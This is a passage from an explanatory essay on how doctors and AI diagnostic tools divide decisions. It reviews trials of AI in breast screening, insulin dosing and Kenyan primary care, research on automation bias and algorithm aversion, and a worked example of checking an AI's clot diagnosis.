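If their errors are independent, the doctor is wrong in 20 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, the same 20% error rate she has everywhere else, and right in the other 80. If every disagreement were settled correctly, the pair would make 20 errors instead of 100. If their errors are fully shared, the doctor is wrong every time the AI is. Whenever they disagree, she is the one who is wrong, so no way of combining their judgments can beat the AI alone.

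Independent errors give the pair a chance to beat the AI, but somebody still has to work out who is right in those 260 disagreements. The pair makes 100 errors if the doctor always defers to the AI, 200 if she always insists on her own answer, and about 150 if she tosses a coin each time they disagree. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements, or more than 78% when the errors partly overlap.

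If the person and the AI had made errors independently, at least one of the two would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews. The bird-watchers got 90% right, close to that ceiling. The people judging hotel reviews got 69% right, so they may have had plenty of useful disagreements with the AI and resolved them badly.

When a person and an AI give different answers, one option is to go with whichever is more confident. This works only if both are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first requirement for a team to do better than its members. A formula can then weigh the two answers by confidence, so that neither the person nor the AI has the last word. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining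 independent human and AI judgments is a well-documented way to do better than either alone, yet few organisations seem to consider it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) use relative accuracy and overlap of errors to define four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. In the table, fully shared errors clearly favour AI dominance, because the doctor's input could only reduce accuracy. If the doctor made 100 errors and the AI made the same 100 plus another 100, she should decide without it. Where their errors differ, both judges are useful. In hybrid review, one checks the other's work, which suits a reviewer who is good at recognising the other's mistakes. In disagreement resolution, the two judge separately, keep the answers they agree on, and settle the rest with a scan or a third opinion. In the example with independent errors, this takes 260 scans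 to prevent 80 errors, or about three scans per error prevented, which is probably worthwhile for a possible clot.

A hospital can place a task in this framework only if it has separate answers from its doctors and the AI for the same patients, and later learns the correct answers. Few hospitals will have all of this. The zone can also differ within one task. Medical Economics mentions studies in which doctors still matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features, so an AI that should decide ordinary cases might need to pass atypical ones to a person. LLMs also learn from much the same textbooks and guidelines as doctors, so it isn't safe to assume that the errors of the two are independent.

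### How much authority AI has in practice

Health systems have already given AI different amounts of authority. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, the AI had little authority but made a large difference to the work by determining whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The AI scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

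The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to the usual two readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI method found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The follow-up therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings because the last screening missed them or they weren't yet visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

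This is the 12% cut reported in headlines, but its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. The evidence was better on sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. This is a strong result for a method that saves nearly half the reading work, and Lund University says that many Swedish regions have begun using the method. But no group in the trial had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI's results or made them worse.

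An insulin app called UpDoc goes further, because it tells patients with type 2 diabetes what dose to take without a clinician approving each change. The clinician sets the limits beforehand. These include the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood sugar and what to do if it goes too low or too high, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. The patient reports readings and symptoms by voice or text and gets instructions back. The law firm Steptoe points out that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while the language model only handles the conversation. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and the company named three American health systems as its first users when it announced the clearance in June 2026.

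In a sense the doctor still has the last word here, because she decides the dosing rule in advance instead of each dose. That can be a better use of her judgement. Insulin doses need frequent small adjustments, and patients lose weeks if each one waits for an appointment. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients using a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while those under ordinary care took more than 56.

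In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease by examining photographs of the retina. It indicates whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a specialist interpreting the pictures. The specialist will catch a wrong referral, but a patient who is wrongly cleared may not be checked again until the next screening. The system therefore has the last word only on patients it clears, and a clinic using it would need to measure how many of them should have been referred.

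In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system is meant to renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the system only has to judge whether it is still safe to continue, which is a much narrower task than choosing a treatment. The danger is that the patient may not think to mention a change, such as a new medicine from another doctor.

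### Accuracy on test cases and results for patients

Much of the case for letting AI decide rests on tests with written or simulated patients. Medical Economics cites one in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such tests can show that an AI knows a lot of medicine, but not how patients would fare if it took over. Most research on clinicians and AI working together has the same limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes.

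A trial in Kenya did follow the patients, at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients without a doctor. Officers in one group used a tool called AI Consult, in which the language model GPT-4o read their notes during the visit. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a green light meant all was well, yellow offered guidance on a small problem, and red warned of a serious one. Officers could ignore any of them. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

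*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients, in which 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI system. Kenyan family physicians then graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't clearly show that the AI helped or harmed patients.

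The simplest explanation is that most people who visit such a clinic get better whatever the diagnosis. If the AI prevented five failures in every 1,000 patients, as the researchers estimate, it would be worth four cents a patient. But one researcher told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, so the result is compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

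It is also possible that the AI improved the notes more than the care. The tool commented on gaps in the notes, and the physicians judged the officers by those notes. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at particular decisions, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, they found no difference between the groups. Officers with the AI were somewhat less likely to identify patients at risk of diabetes.

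The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 195 completely, 573 in part and 232 not at all. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 195 full acceptances were unjustified, the officers ignored some or all of the advice in at least 521 of those cases. In the panel's view, the officers' freedom to reject advice did more harm than good here. I am wary of concluding that the AI should have decided, because both the panel and the AI had only the notes, and an officer might have known that a patient couldn't pay for a test or wouldn't come back for one.

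### Reasons for human authority besides accuracy

Even an AI that predicted the effects of treatment better than any doctor couldn't settle which risks a patient should take. A carpenter who often cuts himself and a retired teacher who lives alone might reasonably make different choices about a blood thinner, even if the odds that it would prevent a dangerous blockage or cause a serious bleed were the same for both. Hindustan Times makes the similar point that an accurate diagnosis doesn't determine whether a treatment is affordable or even wanted.

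An AI might learn to predict such choices, just as the restaurant app predicts what the friends will enjoy, but correctly predicting that a patient would agree to surgery is not the same as getting her consent. Her consent matters because it is her body, and she is entitled to refuse even when refusing is bad for her health.

These arguments give the patient the last word, yet people sometimes use them to defend the doctor's authority to overrule the AI on a question of fact. The American College of Physicians, for example, holds that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it. But if an AI were reliably better than the doctor at telling whether a patient has a clot, and the doctor tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI, respect for patients would be a reason to let the AI answer that question and leave the doctor more time to discuss what to do about it.

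Accountability is a better argument for keeping a professional involved. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility. A patient who has been harmed can reasonably expect somebody to explain what happened, put right what they can and change what went wrong. This expectation exists regardless of who is legally liable.

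People can be responsible for an AI's decisions without approving each one. A doctor who has a few seconds to sign off each AI result can get the blame for errors they couldn't prevent. The people who chose the system, set its limits and decide whether to keep using it have more control over how many patients it harms, so it makes more sense to hold them responsible. This works only if they monitor its mistakes and have the power to switch it off.

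## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Psychologists long studied over-reliance and under-reliance on machines separately. Good experiments led one group to conclude that people defer to machines too readily, and the other to conclude that people give up on them too soon.

### The first experiments

The warning about deference came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated-flight experiment in which an automated aid sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students had ten seconds to press a button when a gauge went into the red.

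Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it, and followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The researchers write in the abstract that students without the aid outperformed the others, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed.

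Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly every trained pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show whether there was a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had never appeared. So people may know that they should check a warning against other evidence, fail to do it, and still believe that they did.

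### What leads people to accept wrong advice

People may skip checking because it takes effort. To find out whether they overlook contrary evidence or see it and dismiss it, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a plane in trouble. She told them that the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and how reliable each source was. The students followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly hadn't looked at the gauges, but it doesn't prove it, because the written cases also spared people from having to judge each source's reliability. If the students in the simulator were saving effort, they didn't use it elsewhere, since those with the aid kept their marker on the moving target no better than those without it and found the task just as hard.

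Two more written cases showed that people sometimes follow a warning because it calls for action, whichever source it comes from. Students tended to stop a car in a safe neighbourhood if either the computer or the gauges indicated engine trouble, even if the other source was more reliable. Skitka treats this as a bias, but it may have been a sensible precaution, because stopping in a safe street is a small inconvenience and a ruined engine is expensive.

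Evidence about chatbots is similar. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who answered medical questions with an AI checked fewer facts and did worse than people without one. Sources that make checking easier seem to help. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that came with citations.

Anchoring can affect even people who are willing to think for themselves. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports a test that gave everyone the same advice and varied only when they saw it. Both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement, and physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. Anchoring may not account for all of the difference, since people who have already committed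 to an answer may stick to it out of pride or consistency.

Confident, well-written explanations make wrong advice harder to recognise. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with help from an algorithm. Explanations improved their decisions when the algorithm was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. These studies varied whether people got an explanation, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of fluent writing.

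A chatbot's warm manner can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Yazan and colleagues gave people either a neutral chatbot or one that delivered the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, though the true increase could be anywhere from slight to nearly fourfold. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources, but those who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other websites.

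Yazan and colleagues emphasise that a chatbot's warmth increased people's agreement with its wrong answers. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong.

There is less evidence than one might expect that time pressure makes people accept wrong advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, a time limit on some of the estimates didn't make automation bias more frequent, although wrong advice seemed to do more damage when experts followed it under the limit. In the 1999 experiment, students without the aid had the same ten seconds and missed almost nothing, so a short deadline alone doesn't explain the errors made with the aid.

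When a machine seldom fails, people stop watching for failures. The students in that experiment stopped watching the gauges closely even though they underrated the aid. On average, they thought it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. A poor opinion of a machine therefore doesn't guarantee that people will watch it closely. The experiment can't show whether rarer failures would have made the students even less watchful, because the failure rate never changed.

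People also put less effort into a job they share, and they may treat a machine as a colleague who is taking care of it. Students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to see whether a human partner would help. The pairs made no fewer errors, though the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough either. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

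### Physicians who saw the results and still followed the AI

In most of these experiments, people never found out that the advice was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments in which 223 physicians could find out. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

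The labels were uninformative, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for either group in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
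|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Right effectiveness rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

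In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels and came to believe that a useless drug worked. They rated the AI's reliability only at the end of the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

Feedback failed to correct them partly because their own treatment decisions affected the recoveries they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group would have recovered and only 14 in the second. The label therefore appeared to be right, but the difference arose because more patients in the first group had received an effective drug. To discover this, a physician would have had to compare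 only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

In the second experiment, the untreated patients were the evidence that the drug didn't work. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and roughly 18 of them would have recovered anyway. Yet the ratings were almost the same as in the first experiment, where the drug did work. For "highly sensitive" patients they were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who got better. The physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage and ignored how well patients did without it.

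Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels could have been reasonable. Doctors learn to work within established classifications, the disease was unfamiliar, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. The data also support this defence, because with only 27 and 17 treated patients to compare, even a careful statistician couldn't have ruled out a real difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. This defence doesn't work for the useless drug, because a true effect anywhere near the physicians' ratings would have produced a visible gap between treated and untreated patients.

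It is also unclear how much this pattern depends on the AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, using labels that were not attributed to an AI. Neither of the new experiments included labels from a human expert for comparison, so physicians might trust any official-looking classification as much. The task was also far simpler than medical practice, where a doctor would know the patient's history and have more than two options.

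### What leads people to reject right advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people can abandon algorithms too quickly. Participants chose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were more reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing them make the same mistake.

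Four years later, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other.

The two results fit together fairly well if we consider what people were comparing the algorithm with and what they had seen it do. People preferred an algorithm's advice to a stranger's. That preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice a doctor or a cook usually faces. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In the work by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion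 was strongest after people had seen the algorithm err.

Expertise also helps people recognise bad advice. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes an experiment in which inaccurate advice led 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced doctors to a wrong diagnosis.

The physicians in the Vinas experiments had also seen evidence against the AI, but they didn't reject it. The difference is probably that a bad forecast is obvious as soon as the result comes in, while no single patient's recovery could show that a label was wrong. People seem to overreact to errors they can see and underreact to errors that appear only when rates are compared.

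Whether people accept AI advice also depends on the kind of decision. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported in 2019 that people were reluctant to use medical AI even when it performed as well as a human provider, largely because they expected a machine to overlook what was unusual about them. Longoni and Cian later found that people favoured AI recommendations when they cared about practical qualities and human ones when they wanted pleasure. Choosing a friend's restaurant recommendation over an app's is a matter of preference, but a patient who rejects a diagnosis from a generally accurate AI is making an error, unless her case is unusual in a way the AI doesn't take into account.

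Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* also mentions the possibility that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. This would fit patients' reluctance to accept algorithms, but it remains a suggestion for future research.

Work on LLMs has since found people making both mistakes in the same short session. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People tended to reject an answer when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot. This helped them avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject many right ones. People who felt they knew the subject agreed with wrong answers more often.

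People who rated their knowledge of AI and chatbots highly did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. This is closer to appropriate reliance than the effect of trust or suspicion, which mostly change how much advice people accept, whether it is good or bad. But this is a correlation from one experiment with six deliberately tricky questions.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

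Suppose a doctor has to judge whether patients with a swollen calf have a clot. She is right 80% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they will disagree on about 230. The model will be right in about 190 of those cases and the doctor in about 40.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has torn a muscle, but an AI model indicates a clot. She knows her own track record and the model's, has no further evidence and has to treat the patient now, so she follows the model. The muscle was in fact torn. She gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but her decision was reasonable, because the model is right 83% of the time when they disagree. If she always kept her own answer in the 230 cases where they disagree, she would make 190 mistakes instead of the 40 she would make by following the model.

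A researcher who looked back at her 1,000 patients would find that wrong advice had overturned a right answer in 40 cases, or 4%. So a sensible policy can produce a figure more than half as large as the 7% in the pathology experiment.

Three things could make it unreasonable for her to follow the model:

- She might be unusually sure. If she has been right 98% of the time when she felt this certain, she should trust herself, because the model is then right in only about 28% of disagreements. The break-even point is 95%, the model's own accuracy. Feeling certain isn't enough, though, unless she has checked how often she is right when she feels that way.
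- She might know that the model is weak on patients like this one. If it is right only 60% of the time for people with a recent sports injury, and she is still right 80% of the time, it will be right in just 27% of their disagreements.
- She might have time for a scan. It can make sense to prefer the model's answer to her own and still be careless to act on either without a test that would settle the question.

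By this standard, the students in the 1999 experiment had a poor excuse for following wrong instructions, and a worse one than a busy pilot who can't look at everything. They knew that the gauges were always right, and they could have caught each error with a glance.

The same reasoning applies to giving up on a machine. If an adviser has been right in 95 of 100 cases and then makes another mistake, its record falls only to about 94%, which is no reason to switch to someone who is right 80% of the time. A person can learn much more from one early mistake by a new adviser. The kind of mistake matters too. If a chatbot calls a recipe with praline nut-free, the cook has good reason to stop trusting it about nuts, but little reason to doubt its oven temperatures.

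## Checking an AI diagnosis as a clinician

Doctors should be better than most people at catching an AI's mistakes, because they know medicine and can examine the patient. But wrong advice lowers their accuracy too, even when they have trained in using AI and are free to ignore it. It is less clear whether they would do better without AI, or whether years of working with AI weaken the skills they need to check it.

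### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test how doctors trained to use AI respond to wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports that all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

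According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

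These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where physicians in the second group got the top diagnosis right only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by advice they never read, so the effect on those who read it was probably even larger.

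GPT-4o is an old model by now, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial measured how doctors respond to mistakes, not how often the model makes them. It can't show whether the 20-hour course helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken it.

### Is flawed advice worse than no advice?

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that flawed AI is worse than none. The physicians whose AI was badly wrong in half the cases scored 73%. The AI would have raised their score if they would have scored 65% on their own, but lowered it if they would have scored 80%.

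Other trials did include doctors without AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. In an American trial of 70 physicians that Life.hu describes, those with conventional resources averaged 75% and those with AI averaged 82 to 85%. These results don't show that the flawed advice in Pakistan was about as good as none, because the doctors and cases were different, and scores depend heavily on how hard the cases are.

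*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a simulated study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level people achieved without AI.

Whether a system does harm overall then depends on how often it is wrong. For example, if correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, doctors do better with the system as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in four. In the Pakistani trial, the AI was wrong in at least half of the second group's cases, which would be an alarming rate for a product in use.

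Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who proposed the four zones for dividing work between doctors and AI, also object that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. If so, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, but shows little about automation itself. An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* offers some support for their view. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it impaired their accuracy to a similar extent.

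The objection is probably right about the psychology, but it doesn't make the problem any smaller for a hospital. A doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult patient a week but consult an AI about every patient. She also knows which colleagues tend to overstate their case. A model can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a colleague's mistake affects only one.

One trial could address both questions by randomly assigning doctors to three groups: no advice, advice labelled as an AI's, and identical advice labelled as a colleague's. Some of the advice in the last two groups would be wrong. Comparing them with the first group would show whether wrong advice is worse than none, and comparing them with each other would show whether it matters that the adviser is a machine. Because colleagues don't phrase advice the way chatbots do, a fourth group should get advice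 that doctors had given on the same cases.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. Qazi and colleagues planned for 25 physicians in each group, which they calculated was enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The difference between an AI's label and a colleague's is likely to be smaller, and detecting a 4-point difference would take about 100 physicians in each group.

### Wrong advice about scans

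Some of the most dramatic figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a category suggested by a pretend AI, presented as a new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

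| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI gets right would wrongly conclude that beginners can supervise it as well as veterans.

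The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time wouldn't stay in use for long. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

Another 2023 study, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI recommendations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in written cases, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. One likely reason is that an image can show what influenced a model without showing that its conclusion is right. A highlighted patch of lung can look like evidence for pneumonia simply because the model highlighted it.

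AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Its result is consistent with the Swedish screening trial, because an AI can help overall and still cause people to miss things they would have caught without it, as the aid in the flight simulator did.

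How much a doctor should be reassured when a system gives no alert depends on how many cases it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. It correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of patients had sepsis, and that patients without an alert still had about a 5% chance of having it. The absence of an alert should therefore have given a doctor almost no reassurance. She couldn't easily have discovered this herself, because she saw the alerts one patient at a time.

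### Errors that nobody planted

In studies with planted errors, researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and how convincing its mistakes look. Two studies from 2026 instead used mistakes that AI systems made on their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 doctors who treat skin disease. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

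With the AI's advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI helped considerably overall. But passages that seemed to support the AI's advice made it more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if at least one passage seemed to support the AI, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

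Those last numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused the difference, since a doctor already leaning towards the AI's answer may be more likely to see support for it. Still, no passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors mistook passages about the right disease or drug for proof of the answer. So when an AI cites a source, a doctor should check whether the passage supports this diagnosis over other possible diagnoses, not just whether it is on the same subject.

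The other study is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about 2%. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those 120, whereas accuracy collapsed in the mammogram study. They would presumably have been wrong anyway in some of the other 108, but the result suggests that the 2023 figures overstate the danger from a good system used on material that the doctor examines in any case.

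Even so, the errors clinicians miss can hurt people. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of cases in which a computer misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

### Working through a case

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot. A diagnosis in words is harder to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. Breaking the work into steps helps: forming a view, listing what the AI's answer fails to explain, finding the test that distinguishes between the possible diagnoses, deciding, and recording why. The patient and probabilities below are invented.

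A 50-year-old man has a swollen, painful calf. The pain began suddenly two days ago as he ran for a bus. He has a bruise by his ankle, and the surface veins stand out more on that leg than on the other. He took a twelve-hour flight last week. The hospital's diagnostic model suggests a blood clot.

The doctor writes down her own view before she looks at the AI's suggestion. She thinks he has probably torn a muscle and puts the chance of a clot at 20%. After seeing the model's answer, she raises that to 30%, because the model is usually good at this. Writing down both numbers treats the AI as one piece of evidence and lets her see how much it changed her estimate. She may still follow bad advice, though. The skin doctors had all chosen an answer before seeing the AI's, and they still gave up a right one in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong.

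She then lists the findings and asks what each diagnosis explains, including her own.

| Finding | Clot | Torn muscle | Burst cyst behind the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen, painful calf | Explained | Explained | Explained |
| Sudden pain while running | Not explained | Explained | Explained |
| Bruise by the ankle | Not explained | Explained | Explained |
| Prominent veins in that leg | Explained | Poorly explained | Poorly explained |

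The clot leaves two findings unexplained. Her own diagnosis doesn't account well for the veins, and she might have missed that if she had looked only for faults in the AI's answer. The list also raises a third possibility, a burst cyst behind the knee, which neither she nor the model had suggested.

She should also check what information the model was given. If nobody entered the bruise, that may explain the disagreement. She can add it and ask again, as long as she doesn't hint at the answer she prefers.

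Thinking harder doesn't always help. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biases do. A doctor who has never heard of burst knee cysts won't think of one by concentrating. If she still can't explain a finding, she should look it up or ask someone.

Next she looks for a test whose result would differ between the candidates. One option is the D-dimer blood test, which detects fragments of dissolving clots. Suppose it is positive in 95% of people with a clot in the leg, but also in 60% of people with an injury like his, because bruises contain clotted blood too. A positive result would raise the chance of a clot only from 30% to about 40%, while a negative one would lower it to 5%. The result would probably be positive, in which case she would still need another test.

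An ultrasound scan is more useful because it gives fewer false alarms, so it distinguishes far better between the possible diagnoses. Suppose it detects 95% of clots, the same share as the other test, but wrongly shows one in only 5% of people without a clot. A positive scan would then raise the chance of a clot to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 2%. The scan may also show a torn muscle or a cyst.

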